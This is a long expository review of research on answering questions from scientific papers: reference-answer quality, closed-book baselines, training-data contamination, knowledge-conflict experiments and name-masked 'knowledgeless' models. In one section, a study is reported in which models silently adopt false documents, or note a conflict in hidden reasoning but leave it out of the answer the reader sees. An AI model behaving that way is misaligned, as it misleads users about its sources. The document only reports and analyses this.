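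Of the 80 worst-scoring answers, 17.5% were clear failures to reason correctly or to see what the evidence implied. Most of the others reflected problems in the data, such as marked paragraphs that made no sense without more context, or author answers that did not follow from the marked text. The share of wrongly marked answers is probably much lower in the whole dataset than in this low-scoring group. Using several measures also helps, since 91% of the correct answers scored above the median on at least one.

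One geoscience question shows how an author's knowledge gets into the reference answer. A reviewer asked whether north-facing slopes in the Elwha area affected how much sunlight reached its glaciers, and therefore where they formed. The author marked a passage explaining that the study's model leaves out shading by the terrain. In the written answer, the author said that the slopes have no effect in the model, but added that in reality they may have been important to past glaciers in the Elwha headwaters. The marked passage says that shading can matter, but it doesn't mention those slopes. The researchers also had GPT-4 tidy up the authors' answers and told it to use only information from the marked text, but it left in the remark about the slopes' real effect.

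A model that sticks to the paper will leave that remark out and may lose points, while one that adds the same information from memory may gain points despite breaking the rule against outside knowledge. To reduce this problem, Baumgärtner and colleagues also score answers against the marked paragraphs. AlignScore, a trained model that estimates how well a reference supports an answer, gave GPT-4o 0.64 against the marked paragraphs and 0.12 against the authors' answers. Much of that gap probably arises because a one-line reference can't support every detail of a longer answer. Still, the marked paragraphs are the better standard for faithfulness, and the authors' answers are more useful for checking correctness.

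Chen and colleagues filtered questions to deal with the same problem in RPC-Bench, where the reference answers come from authors' replies to reviewers. In a final check, they removed another 8.87% of the questions, which were either low-quality or unanswerable from the paper alone. This makes the remaining answers a fairer standard, but it also removes the questions that would test abstention.

This objection applies less to the authors' judgements of whether a question is answerable, since those concern what the paper contains. But PeerQA has only one judgement per question, so we can't tell how often a second reader would disagree. For comparison, QASPER's annotators disagreed on one question in ten.

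Many of the machine-learning papers in PeerQA went through open review, so the reviews and the authors' replies are public, and a model may have seen them in training. The model could then correctly answer a question that the paper leaves open. This would count as a failure to abstain in PeerQA's test, which is right for a reader who asked only about the paper.

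## SciDQA: how well models answer when the paper is taken away

SciDQA's experiments show how much a paper contributes to a model's score by also testing the model without the paper. Singh and colleagues built the dataset in 2024 from 2,937 questions and answers about 576 machine-learning papers.

SciDQA's questions, like PeerQA's, come from peer reviewers. The answers are the replies that the papers' authors posted on OpenReview, a public website where conferences run peer review. A language model extracted 26,085 question-answer pairs from discussions of papers submitted to two major conferences between 2018 and 2022. Two of the researchers read 7,000 pairs and kept those that asked for information in the paper, dropping requests for corrections and questions of opinion. The team then rewrote the pairs so they made sense outside the discussion.

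SciDQA's answers average 105 words, compared with 18 in QASPER. One question asks how an algorithm computes the expectation in a paper's Equation 18, and another asks whether a method called ReMERT works for tasks with no fixed end. Because the researchers kept only questions they expected to be answerable from the paper, SciDQA does not test whether models decline to answer when the paper lacks the answer.

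### Scores with and without the paper

Each model answered the questions in four conditions: with no other text (closed-book), with the paper's title and abstract, with the three passages that BM25 ranked highest, and with the full text.

The main score averages six measures, each on a scale up to 100. Three compare the model's answer with the author's reply. ROUGE counts shared words, while BLEURT and BERTScore use trained models to estimate similarity in meaning. For the other three, model judges rate the answer on relevance, accuracy, completeness and conciseness.

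| | Question only | Title and abstract | Three passages | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all six measures | 48.5 | 50.6 | 46.6 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o, judges only | 63.4 | 66.1 | 53.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all six measures | 46.2 | 48.5 | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, judges only | 57.5 | 61.1 | 56.9 | 62.3 |

These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but GPT-4o's results are still puzzling. The judges scored its answers only 3.4 points higher with the full paper than with no paper, and the title and abstract alone gave it most of that gain. With three retrieved passages, it scored ten points lower than with no paper. The passages may often have lacked the answer, in which case a model that kept to them would have scored worse than one that answered from memory.

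Singh and colleagues counted a model as gaining from the paper if it scored at least two points higher with the paper than it did with the question alone and with the title and abstract. Seven models gained both when given passages and when given the full text: Falcon, Longchat, Gemini Pro, and two sizes each of Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. Four others, including GPT-4o, gained from only one of the two. The rest, including Llama 3.1 70B, scored about the same or worse with the paper.

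This division is less reliable than it looks. For at least five of the seven models that gained, the closed-book BLEURT and BERTScore values are around 0.4 or 0.5, while other models have values around 40 or 50. The researchers appear to have included some 0-to-1 values in the averages without converting them to the 0-to-100 scale. Converting them would raise the smaller Llama 2 Chat model's closed-book score from 26 to about 43 and reduce its gain with retrieved passages from 21 points to about 4.

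The judges' ratings don't have this problem. Falcon was rated 51.8 both closed-book and with the full text, while the smaller Llama 2 Chat was rated about 10 points higher with the full text and the smaller Vicuna about 20 points higher. These gains may not come entirely from the paper, because models that couldn't fit a whole paper in their input answered from one segment at a time, and Llama 3.1 70B, a stronger model, then picked the best of their answers.

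### Why answers without the paper score so well

GPT-4o may have remembered the papers, a possibility Singh and colleagues raise. This could explain why adding the title and abstract improved its answers, since they identify the paper. But an abstract also describes the method, which would help even a model that had never seen the paper guess better.

As with PeerQA, the model's training data may also have included the reviews, which is called training-data contamination. Rewriting the questions and answers makes an exact match with the training data unlikely but preserves their content. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) cites an experiment in which a fairly small model performed at GPT-4's level on tests after training on reworded versions of them. It is impossible to tell from SciDQA's results whether a model remembered a paper or its reviews,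 because both were public and of similar age.

Searching a model's training data would help show whether it contained the answer, but most developers do not disclose that data. *NanoKnow* (2026) uses small models with searchable training data, which lets its researchers sort questions by whether the answer appeared there. The larger models answered more questions without a passage, which the researchers attribute to memorization. Every model improved considerably when given a passage containing the answer.

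A third possibility is that GPT-4o gave sensible general answers. Reviewers often ask about choices that have familiar reasons, and someone who knows the field could give a plausible answer about whether ReMERT suits a continuing task. GPT-4o and its smaller version had the highest average scores without the paper, but this doesn't show whether they remembered or guessed, because stronger models should be better at both. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tests whether models can find the earlier work that inspired a paper, also reports that closed-book recall rises with capability and concludes that this fits both explanations equally well.

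Finally, the scores may not distinguish good answers from vague ones, because a vague answer can be relevant and concise, and those two qualities count for half of a judge's rating. The measures also conflicted when GPT-4o received three passages: its ROUGE score rose from 9.0 to 28.5, while the judges' average fell by ten points. ROUGE also accounts for about half of GPT-4o's 5.5-point overall gain from the full text.

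A small human comparison gives another reason to doubt the judges. One of the researchers answered 28 questions by reading the papers, and the team compared these answers with GPT-4's. They preferred the human answer in 29% of cases, mostly because GPT-4 made factual errors, and rejected both answers in another 18%. Yet among the models given the full text, GPT-4 had the highest average score from the judges, 68.1.

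Singh and colleagues could have tested the judges with deliberately vague answers, or answers to a different question. Without such a control, it is hard to know whether GPT-4o's closed-book score of 63.4 reflects much knowledge of the papers. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reports a similar problem with questions that draw on several papers. Model judges gave slightly higher scores when retrieval was off, even though the answering models then had no sources to cite properly.

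### Stricter scoring and newer closed-book results

Some datasets avoid vague answers by asking for something a program can mark right or wrong. In *AirQA*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) specify the form of each answer, such as a list of two numbers rounded to two decimal places. They criticize earlier measures for rewarding coherent writing over correct facts.

With this kind of scoring, the paper makes a much larger difference. *NeuSym-RAG* (2025) tested a Qwen2.5 model on a related set of questions, AirQA-Real. On questions about a single paper, the model got 5.7% right with the question alone and 28.3% with the full text, cut off at a maximum length. The title and abstract didn't help. The strict scoring accounts for some of the contrast with SciDQA, but the questions are also different, and a plausible reason is much easier to guess than an exact figure.

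The same study suggests that SciDQA's judge scores are not very sensitive to improvements. Replacing ordinary retrieval with a better search system raised one Qwen model's score from 10.5 to 39.6 on AirQA-Real, but only from 56.2 to 60.5 on SciDQA. Better search helps with AirQA-Real's questions that require finding the right paper among thousands, but the score on its single-paper questions also rose by about ten points. *PaperGuide* (2026) still uses SciDQA with a model judge to compare systems that read papers.

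Few closed-book scores exist for the strongest current models on questions about a single scientific paper. The question-only scores on QASPER measure word overlap, not the percentage of correct answers. Outside science, *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) gives a clearer comparison on Mexican regulations. Models answered 16% to 36% of the questions correctly without the relevant text and 97% to 100% with it. No model got a question right without the text but wrong with it. SciDQA's averages can't show whether that happened, because a model could have the same average in two conditions while getting different questions right.

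Closed-book scores also depend on how researchers prompt the model. In the Mexican study, models could decline to answer, so their scores may understate what they could have answered correctly. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) first removed the retrieved text but kept an instruction not to use internal knowledge, and the results suggested that the model had none that was useful. When the researchers told it to answer from its own knowledge, it gave most of the full system's correct answers on one benchmark but almost none on two others.

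### Removing questions that models can already answer

Some benchmarks remove questions that models can answer without the source text, as *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* does. For *RECON*, Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) wrote 1,604 questions about long, invented case files on crimes, patients and financial investigations. They had three models answer every question without the case files, then removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models got right.

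The models could not have remembered the answers, because the case files were invented. Some questions are easy to guess from their wording. In one, a detective has smudged the fingerprints on a coffee mug, and the model has to pick the conclusion that is no longer valid. The correct option is the fingerprint match. Luck would also explain some of the removals, because if three models each chose at random among six options, at least two would be right about 7% of the time.

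Moharir and colleagues report closed-book accuracy of 5.7% on the questions left after the filter. They point out that this figure is too low by design, since they tested the same three models they had used to filter the questions. Another model might answer more of them correctly, from memory or by guessing. The three models could also decline to answer, so a question could remain because a model had low confidence in a correct answer and didn't give it.

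The filter would also skew a test on research papers towards surprising findings, because models can most easily guess results that match what people in the field expect. This is a drawback because readers need correct answers about unsurprising findings too.

When models answer without the paper, it is hard to tell from their answers alone whether they guessed or remembered. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), researchers told six leading models to guess the answers to questions about documents they had not been shown. The models did better than the 50% expected by chance on yes/no questions and those with two options. The researchers attribute this to knowledge from training, but a model could also beat chance by choosing the more plausible option.

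### Papers that the model cannot have seen

A model can't remember a paper that first appeared after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *BioStudyBench* (2026) therefore uses biomedical papers made public after June 2026, the latest cutoff among the models tested. The researchers dropped 95 candidate papers because earlier versions had appeared as preprints, which authors post before formal publication. They chose this design over telling models to ignore what they know, citing evidence that models still use later knowledge when told not to.

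Testing a model on papers newer than its training data rules out memory of the paper and its reviews, but the model could still score well by guessing or because the judge is lenient. If GPT-4o still scored around 63 closed-book on questions like SciDQA's about such papers, memory could not be the main reason for its SciDQA score.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) checked its papers against one large preprint archive to see whether they were new, but acknowledges that earlier versions could have appeared on other sites or on authors' own pages. The researchers searched by hand for earlier versions of 200 papers and concluded that any the archive check had missed made little difference to their results.

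A set of new papers also goes out of date as later models are trained on more recent text. *ScholarCatalyst*'s recent set contains papers published between May and August 2026, and the training cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1 already falls within that period. Another difficulty is that either the old or the new papers may be easier. Every system in *ScholarCatalyst* scored higher on the new papers, so the researchers compared each model with an ordinary search program on the same papers. They found no sign that stronger models had benefited from having been trained on the older ones.

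*Test of Time* (2025) spreads its questions evenly over 26 months of physics and mathematics papers, on both sides of the models' cutoffs, to reduce the risk of comparing two unlike groups. A sharp drop in scores at each model's own cutoff would suggest that the models had been answering from memory, since the papers are unlikely to have become harder at exactly that point.

Chen and colleagues give a weaker argument that memory is not the main cause of models' scores on RPC-Bench. They used papers from 2024 for the test, and scores did not rise steadily from older to newer models. They would expect a steady rise if memory were the main cause. But a newer model may have seen more of the papers and still score lower because it is worse at reading them.

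Researchers can also check directly whether a model has memorized a paper. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) asked models to recite the background and reference list of each paper in its test. The recited backgrounds had almost no overlap with the real text, and 91% of the models answered that they did not know the paper. This is unsurprising, since nearly all the models had training cutoffs before the papers appeared. This check would be more informative for older papers like those in SciDQA, though a model might have memorized a paper's main result without being able to recite its text.

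### Altered facts and invented documents

Researchers can test memory even with a famous source by changing its facts, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) trains models to absorb a text so that they can later answer without it. The original model already knew much of the material and could answer several questions about Super Bowl 50 before it had seen the passage, so the researchers had to use altered facts to check what the model had learned from the text.

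A research paper is harder to alter consistently than a short passage. If someone changes the enrollment in the blood-pressure trial from 240 to 420 but keeps the 36 dropouts, the dropout rate falls from 15% to 8.6%, and every sentence and table that mentions the rate has to change too. Altering facts also works better for names and numbers than for the long explanations in SciDQA. Altered facts can also create a knowledge conflict, which may be harder for the model than ordinary reading.

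Invented documents avoid that conflict. Roig's benchmark, RIKER, uses a program to fill a database with made-up people, properties, amounts and dates, then turn these facts into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations using templates. The same people appear across documents, so a sales agent named in a lease may also have a staff evaluation. Since every fact is already in the database, the program can generate questions with known answers and mark the responses without a model judge. If the documents leak into training data, it can generate a new set.

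Roig tested four models on four separately generated collections and found fairly stable scores. The two best models' scores varied by only 1.5 percentage points, and the weakest model's by 6.1.

RIKER also includes questions about people who don't exist and details that a document leaves out, so any specific answer to them must be invented. In a larger test of ten models, GLM-4.5 correctly answered 96.7% of the questions about facts in the documents and invented answers to 2.1% of the unanswerable questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 was nearly as good at finding facts, at 95.1%, but invented answers to 17.3% of the unanswerable questions. Both models date from 2025.

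Models can still guess answers about invented documents, and Moharir and colleagues had to remove questions for this reason. The lack of realism is a bigger problem. Roig warns that results on leases and staff records may not carry over to scientific literature, and that his documents lack the contradictions, specialist terms and formatting errors of real ones. He suggests that the same method could produce scientific papers from experimental results. But a template that states each result plainly would leave out much of what makes a real paper difficult, including results scattered across tables and conclusions that depend on how the experiment was run.

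## Experiments with documents that contradict what the model has learned

Researchers can use invented documents to prevent a model from answering from memory, or they can deliberately create a knowledge conflict, where a document contradicts what the model has learned. To test a conflict, they usually have the model answer a question from memory, show it a text that supports a different answer, and record which of the two answers it then gives.

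Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, summarize the outcome as a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = remembered answers / (remembered answers + answers from the text)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving 20 remembered answers, 60 answers from the text and 20 that match neither. The ratio of remembered answers to those that are either remembered or from the text is 20/80 = 25%. This excludes the 20 answers that match neither, although they are useless to someone who wants to know what the text contains.

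### Swapped names and fluent falsehoods

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two early results. In a study by Longpre and colleagues, models kept to their memory about 47% of the time, while in a later study they followed the text about 96% of the time. The original studies differ less than these figures suggest.

Longpre and colleagues replaced every mention of the answer in a passage with another name. In one example, they changed a passage about the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought.

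Their main model was T5, which they had trained on a large set of questions. Its memorization ratio was about 30% on the training questions and 27% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, but only 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. The researchers had selected questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, so it may never have known many of the unfamiliar answers without the passage. On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest version of T5 to at least 50% for the largest.

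Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names in a passage makes it unconvincing. If London replaces Washington, D.C. as the American capital but the sentence mentions the Washington Monument, it still contains a clue to the old answer. They therefore had ChatGPT write a new passage for each opposing answer.

The researchers first asked a model to answer a question from memory and explain its answer. ChatGPT then wrote evidence for a different answer, and a separate program checked that each passage supported its intended answer. The researchers also showed the model its own explanation and dropped the question if the model changed its answer, since this suggested that its first answer was not firm.

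On PopQA, a set of simple questions about people, places and creative works, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM2 when two fluent passages both contradicted the model's remembered answer. These models had mostly kept to memory when the researchers only swapped names, so the quality of the passage explains much of the difference between the two studies. Some of the remaining resistance was sensible, since 34 of the 50 cases that the researchers examined involved an ambiguous passage, a question that gave away its answer, or a claim that common sense rules out, such as that snow is black.

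The models were much less receptive when they saw evidence for both answers. GPT-4's ratio was 65% with one passage on each side, and still 50% with two passages against its remembered answer and one for it. This may be the more relevant result for research papers, which often describe the accepted view before disputing it. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) cites a similar finding that, with real documents, models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the text.

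### Five models and 450 questions

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 PopQA questions, split equally among obscure, moderately known and well-known subjects according to Wikipedia page views. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one and put it into one confidently worded sentence. If the question asked who directed a film, for example, the sentence named a different director.

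In the simplest condition, the model saw this sentence followed by the question. In another, it first answered from memory, then received a message with the words "New source disagrees", the contradicting sentence and the question again. A smaller test on 100 questions compared two prompts. In one, the model was told to answer "based ONLY on the following document" and not to use prior knowledge. In the other, it was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

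The table shows how often each model gave the answer in the contradicting sentence.

| | Sentence alone | After the model had answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
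| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

Most models almost always accepted the answer given in a lone sentence. Claude and GPT-5.5 accepted it less often after first giving their own answer, while Gemini's acceptance rate hardly changed. DeepSeek's rate fell the most, but a quarter of its responses gave neither answer, so it kept its original answer only about a fifth of the time.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the model having already committed to an answer. Telling the models in a single message what they had previously answered had much less effect on Claude and GPT-5.5, which still followed the sentence 94% and 98% of the time. But only the longer conversation announced a disagreement, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having answered from the effect of the announcement. Either way, someone who discusses a drug with a model and then uploads a paper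 about it creates a similar situation, so uploading the paper in a new conversation is probably safer.

Models were also less likely to switch to the contradicting answer when the fact was well known. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched on 95% of the obscure questions and 71% of the well-known ones. For Llama, the rates were 85% and 54%. Each 2.7-fold increase in page views lowered the odds of switching by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. If the pattern extends to science, models are more likely to misreport a paper that disputes a textbook claim than one that disputes an obscure result.

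Telling the models to use only the document had the largest effect, and every model then followed the document. The 100% figures appear to leave out responses that gave neither answer, but the rate was at least 91% even in the worst group of questions.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants answers from a single paper, but the test was easy because the "document" was one sentence that stated the answer outright. Many of the conflicts were also weak. The models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly from memory, and a model that guessed a film's director had no firmly learned answer for the document to contradict.

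Jeripity Venkata uses these results to sort the earlier experiments into three situations. When a text stands alone, its coherence matters most. When the model's own answer is also a candidate, how well the model has learned the fact matters most. When the instruction names the source to use, the instruction outweighs both. This account gives a useful reason not to compare figures from different setups. But Jeripity Venkata did not vary the coherence of the texts, so the comparison by Xie and colleagues is still the best evidence on coherence.

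### When the instruction is not enough

Sun and colleagues found that models kept to the source much less reliably. They told GPT-5.2 and five smaller models to answer only from a passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted what the model had learned than when the passage agreed with what it had learned.

One question in these experiments asks what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model has learned that a boulder made them, a passage that attributes them to the gravity of Mars is a plausible contradiction, and one that attributes them to a dance party is an implausible one. Papers seldom contain anything as absurd as the dance party, but plausible contradictions also lowered every model's score.

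Conflict between the passage and what a model had learned had little effect when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, and more when it had to paraphrase or draw an inference. For the blood-pressure trial, a model should therefore have little trouble reporting that 240 patients enrolled, even if it learned a different number in training. It is more likely to make a mistake when asked what the results imply about the drug.

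The opposite instruction, to ignore the passage and use the model's own knowledge, was also unreliable. When Sun and colleagues gave it to GPT-5.2, the model's accuracy was 89% with a passage that agreed with its knowledge and 34% with a plausible contradiction. GPT-5.5 did far better under a similar instruction in Jeripity Venkata's test, where the prompt warned of errors in the document. The warning may not be the reason, because the two tests also used different models and texts. Sun and colleagues tried stronger and weaker wordings of their instructions, which changed the scores but not the pattern.

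### Following a document without mentioning the conflict

All these experiments record which answer a model chooses. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) also examines whether the model tells the reader that it chose between conflicting answers.

The researchers began with 150 difficult multiple-choice questions in health, psychology and economics. They kept 86 that had a plausible wrong answer and that each of five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. A language model then wrote false documents supporting the wrong answers. Each came in three forms: a casual social-media post, a short encyclopedia-style article with references, and a formal paper that imitated a scientific article.

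One question is about a young man with a stab wound to the chest and fluid pressing on his heart. The correct treatment is to drain the sac around the heart, but the false documents recommend draining the space around the lungs.

In a multiple-choice test, the models read an encyclopedia-style article, justified their answer in a few sentences and picked an option. The test used some of the new questions and two older collections of false documents. The models usually chose the document's answer on every set except one of the older collections, whose claims were more obviously false. They pointed out the conflict in only about a third of their justifications.

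Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro fairly often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning, the working text that a model produces before its answer, but left it out of the justification. Many chat programs hide the reasoning by default, so the reader would not learn of the conflict. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, mentioned conflicts far more often in its justification than in its reasoning.

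Models that flagged a conflict usually kept their own answer. Luo and colleagues call the most common failure silent adoption, in which the model follows the document without flagging the conflict. In a noticeable number of cases, Gemini and Qwen flagged the conflict but chose the document's answer. That would be the right response to a question about the document. The prompt did not tell the models which source to use, so the results show their default behavior, not how well they follow instructions.

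In a second test, closer to ordinary work, Luo and colleagues gave the models the false documents with requests such as expanding someone's study notes or updating an emergency department's protocol. GPT-5.4 tended to do the work and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. Only these two models became more cautious when the stakes were higher.

The more formal the document was, the harder it was to tell which claims in a model's answer came from the document and which came from the model. This is a concern for research papers, the most formal of the three types.

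The five models flagged plausible errors least often. They rated each encyclopedia-style document from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (already true), and they flagged nearly all the documents with the lowest rating but only about a quarter of those with the highest. A high rating means that the models took the false document to be correct, so in many of these cases they failed to recognize the error rather than leaving a known error unreported, though the reader gets no warning either way.

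### Reporting an error or warning about it

Luo and colleagues count it as a failure when a model does not point out a false claim. Strict document-grounded answering, by contrast, requires a model to report what the paper claims, including its mistakes. There are good arguments for both positions.

A reader comparing forty trials needs each paper's own conclusion, and a correction the model makes from memory may be wrong. Luo and colleagues found that models occasionally flagged conflicts even in documents written from the correct answers, though some of those documents may have contained errors. New research is especially difficult, because a paper that overturns an accepted view will conflict with a model's memory even when the paper is right.

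However, people act on what they read. A doctor who asks a model to summarize a paper for a treatment protocol would surely want to know that later trials contradict it. If the model doesn't mention the contradiction, the doctor may take that as agreement with the paper. Readers are also least likely to notice the errors that models are least likely to flag.

Strict grading may discourage useful warnings. Under the all-or-nothing rule that Jacovi and colleagues use, an answer would fail if the model added a warning from memory, even a true and important one.

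More careful wording resolves part of this dispute. "The drug lowers blood pressure" sounds like an endorsement, whereas "The authors conclude that the drug lowers blood pressure" accurately reports the paper, even after a later trial shows that the drug doesn't work. This is close to the "According to P, s" test from Rashkin and colleagues. The wording avoids asserting the error but doesn't alert the reader to it.

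Readers also cannot assume that a paper is sound because a model gives no warning. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes an experiment with small edits to research papers. Human annotators judged that about 90% of the edits they checked damaged the paper's soundness, but the automatic reviewers in the study failed to detect such faults. The experiment tested whether the reviewers noticed bad reasoning, not conflicts with facts they had learned, but a model that warns readers about papers would need to notice both.

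### Labeling the sources of an answer

An answer can report the paper faithfully and still include a warning if it keeps the two apart. For the blood-pressure trial, it might read:

> In the paper, the authors conclude that the drug lowers blood pressure. The average upper reading fell from 152 to 140 over twelve weeks, but every patient took the drug, so the trial cannot show how much of the fall the drug caused. Outside the paper, a later, larger trial appears to have found the same improvement with a placebo. It is worth checking that result before relying on the paper's conclusion.

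The middle part warns the reader without adding any outside finding, so a strict grader could accept it. The last part does depend on the model's memory, and it is labelled as something to verify elsewhere. Someone extracting results from forty papers can ask the model to leave that part out.

The parts also need different checks: faithfulness for the statements about the paper, and factual accuracy for the outside warning.

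Xie and colleagues similarly recommend citing sources so that users can judge conflicting evidence for themselves. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions methods that give a separate answer from each source and let the user choose. Luo and colleagues also require that the reader be able to tell the document's claims from the model's own, and in their scoring, citations alone don't meet this requirement.

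Models don't yet reliably present both sides of a contradiction and explain the disagreement. Sun and colleagues tested this in one task by giving models two conflicting passages. GPT-5.2 scored about 60 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 67 when it was not. In a labeled answer, the model may have to supply one side from what it learned in training rather than from a passage.

The labels can also be wrong. A "from the paper" label on a claim from memory could be as misleading as the citations that Abbas and colleagues found on such claims. Labels make an answer easier to check, but readers still need to check it against the paper.

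### Short texts and simple facts

Most of these experiments use a sentence or a short passage and ask for a name, a date or one option from a list. A research paper is far longer, and its main claim may depend on a method, several tables and a number of qualifications. The questions in Jeripity Venkata's test also lean heavily towards films, books and other creative works. The formal documents Luo and colleagues used look more like papers, but a language model wrote them to defend an answer chosen in advance.

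A cautious sentence in a real paper may also influence a model less than these experiments suggest. Scientists tend to hedge, but the contradicting sentences in Jeripity Venkata's test were assertive. Augenstein reports that models make more use of text from fact-checking sites, probably because it is direct and assertive.

Augenstein's group found that a text could override what models had learned more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change over time or are open to dispute. Jeripity Venkata looked for a related effect, using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a sign of instability, and found none after accounting for page views. But the questions in that study mostly concerned settled facts, such as who directed a film. Many scientific claims are disputed, so a paper may have more difficulty overriding what a model has learned about them.

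The most serious gap in these tests for grounded answering is that they detect when a model replaces a fact in the document with one it learned in training, but not when it adds other material from training. Suppose a paper reports 240 patients, the model learned 420, and it answers, "The trial enrolled 240 patients, and chemists first developed the drug for migraine." The answer would get full credit because it follows the paper on the disputed number, even though the second half came from training. Multiple-choice questions cannot reveal such additions at all, because the model can only pick an option.

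## Knowledgeless language models and other ways to weaken a model's memory

Telling a model to use only the document doesn't remove what it learned in training. A more drastic approach is to train a model that has little to remember. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) did this by replacing the names of people, places, organizations and other named things in the training text with meaningless codes. A model can hardly learn where Barack Obama was born if his name never appears in the texts about him.

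Other methods work on an already trained model. Some adjust its word choices as it writes an answer, and others train it further, rewarding it for following the document.

### Training on text without names

First, a named-entity recognizer marks the names in a text. The one Cohen and colleagues used looks for eleven types, including people, companies, countries, products and laws. A second program replaces each name with a placeholder made of its type and a code, such as PERSON184. A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, so a reader can still follow who did what. The same code stands for a different name in another document, which prevents a model from accumulating facts about it.

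The model then learns to predict the next word of this masked text, as an ordinary model does with normal text. When someone uses the model, a program masks the question and the document in the same way. Suppose the blood-pressure paper names a company called Halden as the trial's funder, and a user asks who funded the trial. The model reads that ORGANIZATION7 funded the trial and answers "ORGANIZATION7", and the program changes this back to "Halden".

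Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text was masked. The models had 135 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens. The table shows results for the pair with 1.7 billion parameters. LAMA is a set of simple facts to complete, and Natural Questions and TriviaQA are collections of general-knowledge questions.

| | Training tokens | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
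|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, closed-book | 2.5 billion | 34.7 | 3.9 |
| LAMA, with a passage | 2.5 billion | 43.2 | 48.5 |
| LAMA, closed-book | 10 billion | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| Natural Questions, with retrieved passages | 10 billion | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Natural Questions, share declined | 10 billion | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA, with retrieved passages | 10 billion | 52.8 | 63.4 |

Masking removed nearly all the factual recall that LAMA measures, and the model became better at answering from a passage. Some of the improvement on Natural Questions may come from the model declining to answer more often. If the scores cover only the questions that each model attempted, the gain over all questions is about half as large.

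The test closest to grounded answering let the models search Wikipedia. The ordinary model gave unsupported answers to 21.5% of the Natural Questions items and the knowledgeless one to 13.2%. The knowledgeless model also searched more often, for 56% of the questions compared with 41% for the ordinary model.

### Where the gain comes from

Masking names weakens a model's memory much more than masking random words. When Cohen and colleagues masked names, average closed-book accuracy on two tests fell from 34.1% to 2.9%. Masking random words at the same rate lowered it only to 28.7%. Replacing names with other real names of the same type also helped less than masking them, raising the Natural Questions score to 38.1.

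The masking has to be used from the start of training. When the researchers continued training an ordinary model on masked text, its closed-book accuracy fell only to 28.5%, so the amount of extra training they used isn't enough to convert an existing model.

Part of the gain probably comes from masking the question and passage when the model is used, rather than from the model's lack of knowledge. A placeholder shows the type of thing it stands for, so a question beginning with "who" leaves only a handful of candidates in a short passage. On FEVER, a test of whether a passage supports a claim, the knowledgeless model scored 93.8 with masked text and 89.6 with real names. The lower score is still above that of every ordinary model in the main comparison, but the difference is large. The ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, don't test an ordinary model on masked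 questions and passages. That result would be useful because masking alone would take much less compute than training a new model.

### What masking would miss in a research paper

Cohen and colleagues did not test the method on research papers, and some of its details suggest that papers would be difficult. They checked 50 training documents by hand and estimated that the recognizer misses 10% to 13% of names. They expect these to be mostly rare names, which matter little in general text but are often the subject of a research paper. The eleven types also don't include genes, chemicals or algorithms, so the program might well leave the name of the blood-pressure drug visible.

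The program also gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, because it doesn't match different names for the same person. Papers often introduce a long name and then switch to an abbreviation. If a question uses "LED" and the relevant passage says "Longformer-Encoder-Decoder", masking could remove the only visible link between them.

Numbers and dates stay in the text because it would make little sense without them, and ordinary words stay too. The model can still learn that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke, so it could add this to an answer about a paper that never mentions stroke. Masking every medical term would prevent that, but then the model wouldn't know what "single-arm" means. Hiding names removes much of the knowledge a model could add to an answer and leaves most of what it needs to understand a paper, but other words carry some of both kinds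 of knowledge.

The models are also very small by current standards, and the researchers had to fine-tune them (train them further) on examples from each benchmark. On a set of language-understanding tests, the knowledgeless version of one model averaged 65.8 and the ordinary version 64.4. The publicly released model with the same design, which had far more training, scored 68.5. Masking doesn't seem to damage basic language ability at this scale, but nobody has shown that it would produce a capable general assistant.

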